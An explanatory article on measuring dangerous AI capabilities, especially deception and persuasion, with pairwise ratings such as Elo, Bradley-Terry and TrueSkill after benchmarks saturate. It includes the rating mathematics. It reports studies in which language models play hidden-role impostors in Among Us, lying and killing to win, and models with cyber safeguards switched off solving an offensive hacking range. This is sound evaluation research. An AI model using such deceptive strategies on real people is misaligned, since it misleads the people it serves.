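# Pairwise ratings as a measure of dangerous AI capabilities after benchmarks saturate

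## Why would anyone rate models against each other instead of scoring them on a test?

A pairwise rating estimates how good a competitor is from its wins and losses against others. Chess federations have used such ratings for decades. AI researchers now compute them for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some propose using them to measure deception and persuasion, two abilities that matter for safety. Researchers usually score models on a benchmark, a set of tasks that is the same for every model. Unlike a benchmark score, a rating has no maximum, at least on paper, and only the difference between two ratings means anything.

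### Deception, persuasion and the difference between can and does

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should check advanced models for dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could let a model do extreme harm. They listed nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, and persuasion and manipulation. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers never wanted.

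On their list, deception is a set of skills: making up false statements that people believe, predicting how a lie will affect the person who hears it, and keeping track of what to withhold. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it more broadly, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, someone can deceive using only true statements, for example by selling a flood-damaged car and talking only about its new tyres. Some of the cases that Park and colleagues collect involve no statements at all. AlphaStar, a program DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, sent troops to one place as a distraction while attacking elsewhere. The definition leaves open whether an AI system literally has beliefs or goals. It covers only regular patterns of behaviour, so a chatbot that gets a date wrong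 by accident is not being deceptive.

Persuasion is the ability to shape what people believe and get them to do things they would not otherwise do. It overlaps with deception, since Shevlane and colleagues include persuading people of things that are untrue, but it can be honest, as when a doctor talks a nervous patient into a vaccination.

Safety researchers distinguish between a model's capability and its propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) describe propensity as what a system tends to do. A model might be able to talk a pensioner out of their life savings but never do so unprompted. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do under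 pressure if they had dangerous tools, found that a model's general capability was largely decoupled from its safety propensity.

Capability and propensity are harder to separate in a measurement. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. It will probably do worse at persuasion tasks, and someone who saw only the result might conclude that it lacked the skill. Evaluators also differ in which of the two they want to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. People who propose ratings for deception and persuasion mostly want to measure capability.

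### When a test stops separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. If the top models cluster at a low score, that is stagnation, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence for this is weak.

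A test's ceiling is the highest level of ability it can measure, and it is often below 100% because some questions have faults, such as an incorrect problem statement, that make a perfect score impossible or a matter of luck. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this point about the hacking tests discussed below.

Saturation is a particular problem for safety testing because companies have used low scores to justify releasing their models. They reasoned that a model that can't pass a biology quiz is very unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon, as Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. This argument was already weakening in 2024. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, came out that July, and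 by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score removes the evidence that a model is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and once every new model scores high, the test provides little further information.

The clearest recent cases come from cybersecurity. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that the firm's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin had concluded that those benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells a rival form of testing, so its claims deserve some skepticism.

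Epoch AI has a better case, because it shows a saturated test misleading people. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But many of those benchmarks were close to their maximum, and two models near the maximum will look alike however different they are. Epoch AI then built an index that took in newer and harder tests. On that index Mythos Preview stood about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 only two or three. (Part of the confusion had a duller cause: some evaluators had tested an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.)

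Harder tests have solved the problem of saturation so far, but new ones may not last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has spent much of 2026 building harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the range that Mythos Preview completed in April, and its designers didn't deliberately include a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved the range in every run they completed. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Results went from complete failure to consistent success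 with almost nothing in between, so measuring only whether a model solves Zero Energy can't rank the two Astra models or show whether a later model improves on them.

### Two answers out of two hundred

Suppose an older model answers 196 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly (98%) and a newer one answers 198 (99%). They make six mistakes between them. If the models were equally good, each mistake would be as likely to come from one as the other, like a coin toss. Chance alone would then give the older model four or more of the six mistakes about a third of the time.

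The textbook formula gives the same result. A score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which makes the standard error of the difference between the two scores about 1.2 percentage points here. By the usual convention, the 1-point gap would have to exceed roughly 2.4 points to count as real. (Akhtar and colleagues use a test of this form but deliberately reduce the question count, which makes it even harder for a gap to count.) Even a perfect score would be only weak evidence that the newer model is better. The older model would have made all four mistakes, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each mistake were equally likely to come from either model.

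The two models could also compete directly, for example at deceiving each other. Their test scores are compatible with the newer model winning 64% of these contests. Over 200 contests, that would be 128 wins to 72, a margin the newer model would reach less than once in ten thousand such series if the two were equally good. The 64% is an assumption and can't be calculated from the test scores. It is a convenient figure because it corresponds to a 100-point lead on the Elo rating scale used in chess. The test can miss a difference this large because both models find its questions easy, whereas the difficulty of a contest depends on the opponent.

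### Contests and votes

A pairwise comparison of two models ends in a win for one of them or, if the rules allow it, a draw. A statistical formula turns many such results into a rating for each model. The results usually come from games or judges.

The rules of a game determine who has won. Researchers interested in deception favour social deduction games such as Mafia and Among Us, in which some players hide their role and the others try to identify them. At the end of the game, everyone knows whether a model with a hidden role avoided being identified.

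When no rules can settle which model did better, a judge decides. For example, two models each write an argument for the same claim, and a person or a third model picks the more convincing one. The best-known system of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023. A visitor types in any question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a famous name can't sway it, and turns the votes into a public ranking. Chatbot Arena made the method familiar, though its votes measure which answers visitors prefer rather than how well models can deceive.

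There is some direct evidence that comparing models in pairs recovers information that the scores have lost. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, started from benchmark questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly and kept only correct solutions, so the score carried no information. A judge model compared two models' transcripts, the full records of how they had solved a task. The researchers then used its verdicts to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was less than a fifth of the error from scores alone. Having a judge grade transcripts one at a time worked far less well, with an average squared error of 1.01, against 0.26 for pairs.

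That is a good result for comparison as a technique, but it concerns science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity and provides no direct evidence about deception. Pairwise judging was also inconsistent, failing to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods checked in mathematics and science. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such errors are worrying in a safety test because new kinds of model are the ones people most want to know about.

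### The case for ratings

The best argument for ratings is that a contest gets harder whenever someone enters a better model, without anyone writing new questions, whereas a benchmark's difficulty is fixed once it is finished. Zero Energy relied on a guess about what would be difficult for models that did not exist yet, and the guess was too low. Tournament organisers can instead match a new model against the best of the old ones and raise its rating if it wins more often than expected. That model then becomes an opponent for next year's. Chess shows that this can work far beyond the human level. Programs overtook the best players long ago, and enthusiasts still rank them by making them play each other, though no grandmaster could write an exam to do this.

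Rating models against each other seems to suit deception and persuasion better than most other skills. An answer key can't score a lie, because whether it works depends on who hears it, and a story that fools a weak model may not fool a sharper one. A contest measures how hard it is to deceive a particular opponent. It also bears on whether models are getting better at deceiving faster than other models are getting better at catching them, which safety researchers badly want to know.

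There are several reasons to doubt pairwise ratings. A rating depends on the opponents or judge used, and others might have given a different result. Model A can usually beat B, and B usually beat C, while C usually beats A, and one number per model can't represent that pattern. A model's rating may also change just because the pool of opponents has changed. A 100-point lead over another model doesn't show whether either could fool a human, let alone whether a company should withhold one of them. A model that refuses to lie will lose a game that requires lying, even if it is capable of lying well. Contests may also saturate, as benchmarks do, if they reach a point where better play no longer changes who wins.

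## How are Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill ratings calculated?

Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill all predict a game's result from the difference between two ratings, but they calculate those ratings differently. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after every game, Bradley-Terry fits all the ratings at once to the whole record of games, and TrueSkill also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. The choice of method can change the ranking of closely rated models, and it matters particularly for deception games because many involve teams and unequal roles.

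### What a lead means

Arpad Elo developed his system for chess in 1959, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so in a game without draws E is A's chance of winning. The 400 only sets the scale of the ratings, so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

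| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

When rating leads are added together, the odds multiply. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A leads C by 400 points, and the formula predicts that A will beat C ten times for every loss, even if the two have never met. This is a strong assumption, and it fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Large leads are also hard to measure. At 800 points the weaker player wins about one game in a hundred, so a couple of upsets can change the estimate a lot.

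### Elo: one game at a time

After each game, both players' ratings change according to the same rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the player's actual score, E is the expected score, and K limits how far one game can move a rating. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that chess has conventionally used a K of 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players.

Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1600. The winner had a 36% chance of winning, so it scored 0.64 more than expected and gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points. The loser drops by the same amount. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 12 points and its opponent would have lost 12.

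Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. If two players both start at 1500, and A wins their first five games and B the next five, A finishes at about 1475 and B at 1525. If B wins the first five instead, the ratings swap. This happens because A gains fewer points from each win as its rating rises, then loses more points when it is beaten as the favourite. That is reasonable for chess players, since someone who loses five games in a row may have got worse. But a language model with fixed weights doesn't get better or worse between games, so their order shouldn't affect its rating.

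Boubdir and colleagues measured the problem by simulating 1,000 games between two models and replaying the results in different orders. When the better model won at least 60% of the games, its rating was stable. When it won about half, a single ordering could rank the weaker model higher, and larger values of K made this worse. They found the same pattern in human votes on real models, where two versions of Dolly, an early open model, had split their comparisons 51 to 49. They advised averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orderings.

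A small K can also give the wrong ranking. In another of their simulations, A beat B in 75% of games, B beat C in 51%, and A never played C. With K at 1, C's average rating over 100 orderings of the games was 1361, while B's was 1343. B had lost points to A and C had not, and the updates were too small for B's slight edge over C to make up the difference. With K at 16, B ranked above C.

These findings are now mostly of historical interest for language models, because the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, stopped using online Elo that same year. LMSYS, which then ran it, explained the change in a post of the same name (LMSYS, 2023). Elo's rule lets chess clubs update ratings without a central record, but LMSYS had the full record of votes, and most of its models did not change. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains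 that an online rating never settles, which is a drawback if ability is fixed and an advantage if it isn't. The online method still has some use for language models, because a company can alter a model behind its public interface without telling anyone.

### Bradley-Terry: all the games at once

The Bradley-Terry model predicts games with the same curve as Elo, but its ratings are the set of strengths that makes the observed results most probable. Ernst Zermelo developed the model for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

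Give each model i a strength θᵢ. The probability that i beats j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the likelihood of the whole record is the product of pᵢⱼ^wᵢⱼ over every ordered pair of models. It is easier to work with the logarithm:

log L = Σ wᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

At the maximum, a small change in any θᵢ makes no difference to log L. Differentiating with respect to θᵢ and setting the result to zero gives, for every model i,

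Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of games between i and j. The left side is the number of games that i won, and the right side is the number it should have won according to the ratings. The fit is therefore the set of strengths at which every model's expected wins equal its actual wins.

Suppose each pair of three models plays ten games. A wins seven against B and seven against C, and B wins seven against C, so the totals are 14, 10 and 6 wins. The fitted ratings place A 100 Elo points above B and B 100 above C. At those ratings, A's expected wins are 6.4 against B and 7.6 against C, which differ from the actual seven against each but add up to the same total of 14.

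The fit depends only on each model's total wins and how many games each pair played. If A had won all ten games against B, B all ten against C, and C six of ten against A, the totals would still be 14, 10 and 6 and the ratings would not change, even though C beat the top-rated model in most of their games. It's therefore worth checking the results for each pair as well as the ratings.

A computer finds the strengths by repeated adjustment. Zermelo's method writes each strength as πᵢ = e^θᵢ, starts from any guess, and replaces each πᵢ with the model's total wins divided by the sum of nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). In the example, if every π starts at 1, the first pass gives 1.4, 1 and 0.6, and later passes spread the values out until they stop changing. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the calculation and cut the average number of passes from about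 1,270 to 12 in simulated tournaments with 1,000 players. With a few dozen models, either method is quick.

The strengths are in units of natural log-odds, whereas Elo uses powers of ten. To convert them, Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use the standard formula

rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

One unit of θ is therefore about 174 Elo points. The 1500 is arbitrary. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change the differences between ratings, so every prediction would stay the same and no number of games could show which version was right. In statistical terms, the model identifies only differences. Whoever calculates the ratings has to fix the scale, for example by making the strengths average zero or by giving one model a fixed score. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*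 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena gave Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, a score of 1,114. A score of 1,300 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with a score of 1,300 on another unless something links the two.

### A model that never loses

Suppose A has beaten B in all five of their games. If p is A's chance of winning each game, the likelihood is p⁵, which is largest when p is 1. No finite rating lead gives a 100% chance of winning, so the fitted lead is infinite. Glickman (2026) uses this example in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* and describes the result as faithful to the likelihood but rarely a satisfactory prediction, since B might well win the sixth game.

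The ratings are all finite only if there is no way to divide the competitors into two groups such that one group has won every game between them (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). If every new model beat every old one every time, the fit could still rank the models within each generation, but the gap between generations would be infinite, so the ratings could not measure how fast the ability was growing.

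The usual remedy is regularisation, which pulls the ratings towards each other unless the results strongly support a difference. One method, ridge regularisation, subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared strengths. Another adds imaginary results. Newman credits each player with one win and one loss against an imaginary average player. Glickman also describes adding a small fraction of a win and of a loss for each side in every pairing. He suggests choosing the fraction by deciding how likely a player that has won its only game should be to win its next.

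These choices greatly affect the rating of an unbeaten model. After the five wins, Newman's method puts A about 380 points ahead of B. Glickman's fractional games put it about 1,080 points ahead if the analyst decides that a single win should imply a 99% chance of another. Online Elo, with K at 32 and equal starting ratings, puts it 134 points ahead. Under Newman's method, the lead would grow to about 720 points after 50 straight wins, even if neither model's ability changed. An unbeaten model's high rating therefore reflects the number of games and the analyst's settings as well as its skill, and it would be more useful to test the model against an opponent that can beat it.

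### TrueSkill: a rating with its own uncertainty

In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present a rating system they designed for Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service. They needed to rate individuals from the results of team games, sometimes with more than two teams, and to quickly find suitable opponents for newcomers.

TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve starts with a mean, μ, of 25 and a standard deviation, σ, of 25/3, or about 8.3, so under TrueSkill a newcomer's skill is probably between 8 and 42. Players don't perform equally well in every game, so TrueSkill models performance in each game as skill plus random noise with a standard deviation, β, of about 4.2. The player with the better performance wins, but the game is a draw if the two performances are within a set margin of each other.

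After a game, TrueSkill applies Bayes' rule: it shifts weight towards the skills that make the result more likely. The exact answer is no longer a bell curve, so the system replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and uses that as the starting point for the next game. In a game between two players without draws, the calculation goes as follows when A beats B:

1. Find the total spread, c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²).
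2. Find how strongly the ratings favoured the winner, t = (μ_A − μ_B)/c.
3. Find the surprise, v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ is the area to its left. An upset makes v large.
4. Raise A's mean by vσ_A²/c and lower B's by vσ_B²/c.
5. Reduce the uncertainty by multiplying A's variance by 1 − v(v + t)σ_A²/c², and B's by the same expression with σ_B².

In TrueSkill, if two newcomers play, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. If a newcomer instead beats a veteran whose mean is also 25 but whose standard deviation is only 1, the newcomer gains 5.4 points and the veteran loses less than 0.1. Elo with a single K would move both ratings by the same amount, even though one result is much stronger evidence about a new player's skill than about a veteran's.

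If skills can change, TrueSkill adds a little variance between games, so the uncertainty in a rating never falls to zero. Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ, a deliberately conservative estimate that starts at zero, so a player could top the list only by being good and playing enough games to make σ small.

For team games, TrueSkill models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances and assumes that the team with the higher total wins. After each game, it adjusts each member's mean in proportion to that member's variance. Two equally uncertain teammates therefore receive the same adjustment, even if one contributed more. TrueSkill can distinguish their skills only if they also play in other teams, so partners should change regularly in a game like Mafia.

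Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test version of Halo 2, a shooting game. The overall difference was small. TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner in 32.4% of one-on-one games and Elo in 33.2%, while Elo did slightly better in games between teams of four. TrueSkill was more clearly better at finding close matches. They suspected that adding up players' performances didn't suit the small-team games, most of which were capture-the-flag. Adding up performances may suit deception even less, since one careless liar can expose the whole team's deception.

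### Draws, and a comparison of the three

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of games | Changes the ratings | Makes no difference | Can change the ratings, because each update is approximate |
| Uncertainty | None in the basic system | Calculated after the fit | Part of every rating |
| Ties | Half a win each | Half a win each, or a third outcome with its own probability | Two performances within a set margin |
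| Team games | Need a workaround | Need an extension | Built in |

Bradley-Terry is the best of the three for one-on-one contests between models that don't change. TrueSkill makes more sense for teams, or when a new model has played only a few games.

The simplest way to handle a draw is to count it as half a win for each side. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's statistical assumptions but can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths. A more careful method, which the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, gives draws their own probability:

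P(draw) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Here ν sets how common draws are overall. Draws are most likely when the two strengths are equal, so a draw is evidence that the players are well matched.

Treating a draw as evidence of equal strength is plausible for chess but doubtful for language models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined about 160,000 votes from three Chatbot Arena datasets, in which 30 to 40% of votes were draws. They ran four rating systems, including Elo, TrueSkill and an online form of Bradley-Terry, with and without updating the ratings after draws. Ignoring draws made the ratings slightly better at predicting later results, including later draws. The average relative gain was 3% for Elo and about 1% or less for the others. Leaving out the same number of random votes didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from using less data.

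Draws seemed to depend more on the question than on the models. They were 37% more likely on the questions that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective, but were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. Pairwise votes can therefore saturate on easy questions, as benchmarks do. A persuasion contest could also saturate if the judge believed whatever either model told it. Counting such draws as half-wins would make the models look more alike than they are.

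### Separate ratings for liars and detectives

The two sides in a social deduction game need different skills. If each player has a single rating, one who lies well but detects lies poorly could be rated the same as one with the opposite strengths, so the rating would be of little use for measuring deception.

In rating sports teams, Butler and Whelan treat a team at home and the same team away as two separate competitors, each with its own strength. In a deception game, each model could likewise have one rating for the hidden role and another for the detective role. Every game is then between one model's hidden-role version and another model's detective version, so the usual fitting method applies unchanged.

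A simpler alternative is to keep one strength per model and add a single bonus for the side that the rules favour. This assumes that good liars are equally good at catching liars, which is one of the things researchers want to find out.

Rating each role separately bases each rating on fewer games and makes it more likely that a model will be unbeaten in one of its roles. The rules can also favor one role. If they let the hidden side win 60% of games no matter who plays, hidden-role ratings will be about 70 points higher than detective ratings, so a model with that gap between its two ratings may be no better at lying than at detecting. It is safer to compare different models' ratings in the same role.

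### How many games are enough?

If two models play n independent games and one wins a share p of them, the standard error of the rating gap is roughly

174 / √(n p(1 − p))

For two evenly matched models, 100 games give a standard error of about 35 points. A gap has to be about twice that to count as real, so a lead of 60 points could be luck.

Setting the gap equal to two standard errors gives the number of games needed to detect it. A 100-point gap takes about 50 games and a 20-point gap about 1,200, because a gap one-fifth the size takes roughly 25 times as many games. These numbers are low for planning an experiment, because if the true gap is 100 points, the estimate from 50 games will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about 100 games, or 2,400 for a gap of 20 points. That's feasible for quick votes on chatbot answers, but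 expensive for long games of Mafia with several models at the table.

With many models, the standard way to estimate uncertainty is the bootstrap. The researcher draws games at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original, and then refits the ratings. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings gives its confidence interval. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this 100 times for *SciArena*, a leaderboard on which researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. For *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the bootstrap with the "sandwich" formula for standard errors, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe the results exactly. They chose the sandwich formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples.

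The bootstrap works badly for models with near-perfect records. If a model has lost only once, about 37% of the resampled sets will not include that loss, and without regularisation the model's rating in those sets is infinite.

Confidence intervals can be too narrow if the results aren't independent. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had four language models each write a research proposal from the same literature, then compared the proposals in all six possible pairs. Resampling each group of six together, instead of treating the pairs separately, made the intervals 11 to 27% wider but didn't change the ranking. Deception games raise the same issue. One game of Mafia can produce a dozen pairwise results from the same conversation, so the game is the right unit to resample.

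Close rankings can be fragile even with many votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the votes that most affected Chatbot Arena's ranking and found that removing just 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. This is a worst case, since they chose the votes for their effect. Rankings were more sensitive when the scores were close. Arena, as the site is now called, has since started publishing a range of possible ranks next to each model's position, based on all the models' confidence intervals.

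Bootstrap resampling cannot reveal an error that affects every game in the same way. Kargi and Salinas found that language models acting as judges exaggerated the gaps between weak and strong models compared with human votes. Repeating the bootstrap reproduced the distortion because every resampled set came from the same judge.

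## What do ratings from deception games show?

Ratings from deception games show which models tend to win when the rules give them something to hide. They are weaker evidence of which models deceive well, because a player can win without misleading anyone. Most of the research uses text versions of Among Us, a video game in which a spaceship's crew try to work out which of them is killing the others. Two studies of the game, about a year apart, reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether better models are better at deceiving.

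### Deception Elo and Detection Elo

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) wanted to see models deceive in pursuit of a longer-term goal, rather than make a single false statement because a prompt called for it. They gave the models the rules of the game but no advice on how to mislead people. Like Park and colleagues, they count misleading actions and misleading true statements as deception.

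Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, and only the impostors knew who was who. Crewmates moved between rooms doing tasks, while impostors pretended to do tasks and killed crewmates. When someone reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors discussed for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject. The crewmates won if they finished all their tasks or ejected both impostors. The impostors won if they killed enough crewmates or if 50 time steps passed first.

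The researchers ran 2,054 seven-player games for about $2,000, filling the seats at random from 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Each model has a Deception Elo from its games as an impostor and a Detection Elo from its games as a crewmate. Both use the ordinary Elo update, with K = 32 and a starting rating of 1500, except that the opponent's rating is the average rating of the players on the other side. When a pair of impostors wins, both gain points regardless of how much each contributed.

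Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo ratings than the other models. In Detection Elo, smaller models and models without reasoning did about as well as the best ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also plotted both ratings against the models' release dates. Newer models had higher Deception Elo, but Detection Elo showed no upward trend. The plot covers only 18 models, and several of the newest are reasoning models, so it can't separate the effect of time from the effect of reasoning.

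Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games between two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4. Llama did better as the impostor and Phi-4 as the crewmate. They took their results as a sign that progress at the frontier improves deception more than detection, though they called this an "impression". If they are right, it may get harder to use AI systems to catch each other lying as models improve.

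Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe Deception Elo as an unbounded measure and expect the game to outlast benchmarks that saturate quickly. They argue that a multiplayer game sets no limit in advance on how sophisticated the play can become, and that today's models are far from playing this one perfectly. The formula has no maximum, but a rating can keep rising without measuring deception, because an impostor can also win by killing efficiently when nobody is nearby, by running out the clock, or when the crewmates throw out one of their own without any encouragement. In one set of game records that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used to test lie detectors, 77% of the actions involved no speech.

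### Measuring beliefs instead of wins

To find out whether impostors win by deceiving, a researcher has to know what the other players believed. Mirakhor (2026) measures these beliefs in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, using a modified version of the game called AmongUs-X. Before anyone speaks in each meeting, every player states how likely it thinks each of the others is to be an impostor. The players answer again after the discussion, just before they vote.

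Mirakhor defines an impostor's deceptive efficacy as the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it over the meeting:

ΔS = (1/n) × Σ (suspicion before − suspicion after)

The sum runs over the n living crewmates. If they give an impostor a 30% chance of being guilty before the discussion and 20% after it, the impostor's deceptive efficacy is +0.10, and if their estimate rises from 30% to 40%, the efficacy is −0.10. A crewmate's detection skill is one minus the average squared error of its stated probabilities, so a crewmate who was certain and right about everyone would score 1.

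Mirakhor tested 21 models in 8,718 games, each with four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. In 1,920 games, a model played against copies of itself (self-play). In the other 6,798, one model played all the crewmates and a different model played all the impostors (cross-play). Cross-play excluded GPT-5.4 because it was too expensive.

Mirakhor then used three methods to rate each model in cross-play for each role, and measured how closely the ratings correlated with the skills. A correlation of 1 means that rating and skill rise together in a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

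| Correlation across 20 models | "Elo" | Bradley-Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewmate rating and detection skill | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Impostor rating and survival score | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Crewmates with high ratings tended to be good at identifying impostors, but impostors with high ratings were hardly any better than others at lowering suspicion. Impostors' ratings were more closely related to a survival score, which combines how long an impostor lasted with how many crewmates it killed.

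In self-play, every model's average deceptive efficacy was negative, ranging from −0.167 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.005 for a small DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek score is too close to zero to count as a real effect. Crewmates usually left a meeting more suspicious of the impostor than before. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing and surviving, and that ratings based on wins "miss impostor deception entirely".

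Suppose one impostor talks its way out of trouble at every meeting, while another kills twice in the first few turns and barely speaks again. If they win equally often against the same opponents, they get the same rating. Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill can't fix this, because they use the same wins and losses as Elo. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs information about how they won.

### How far does the criticism hold?

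Every model raised suspicion of itself, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models deceived poorly. Discussions give crewmates information, so a sensible crewmate should on average become more suspicious of the real impostor, however well the impostor lies. If suspicion rose by 5 points but would have risen by 15 had the impostor said nothing, the impostor deceived the others quite effectively and still scored −0.05. Mirakhor has no games with silent impostors for comparison. The measure also combines the effects of the impostor's words and everyone else's accusations.

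Deceptive efficacy also doesn't measure what happens between meetings. An impostor that pretends to do its tasks and avoids being seen near a body is deceiving people, under both Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's definition and the broad one that Park and colleagues use. If almost no one suspects it when the meeting starts, suspicion of it can't fall much further, so its deceptive efficacy will be near zero or negative. The impostors that are best at concealment could therefore have some of the worst scores. A survival score measures some of this skill, but also many things unrelated to deception.

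AmongUs-X also helps impostors lie. After each kill, the simulator chooses an alibi for the impostor, and for each meeting it offers three ready-made cover stories. If an impostor's statement gives it away, a filter rejects the statement and the model has to try again. The simulator also helps listeners by checking claims about where players were, and it can put a "lie detected" warning in a listener's prompt.

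Mirakhor had a good reason for this, since impostors without help often confessed to their kills or failed to produce a usable alibi, and these blunders decided games before persuasion could matter. But making up a believable falsehood and keeping track of what to withhold are two of the skills that Shevlane and colleagues list under deception, and the simulator does much of both here. The model still has to choose a story and defend it. Models probably differ less in that ability than in deception as a whole, and smaller differences would make a correlation harder to find.

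Twenty models are also very few for this kind of analysis. Mirakhor reports a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.42 for the correlation of 0.22, but calculated it by resampling meetings while keeping the same models, so it doesn't show how much the result might change with different models. The standard formula for a sample of 20 gives a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.60. For the survival score's correlation of 0.47, it gives about 0.03 to 0.76. These two intervals overlap so much that the thesis doesn't establish that ratings correlate more strongly with survival than with deception. Some link between survival score and wins is also to be expected, since the score counts kills and killing is one way to win.

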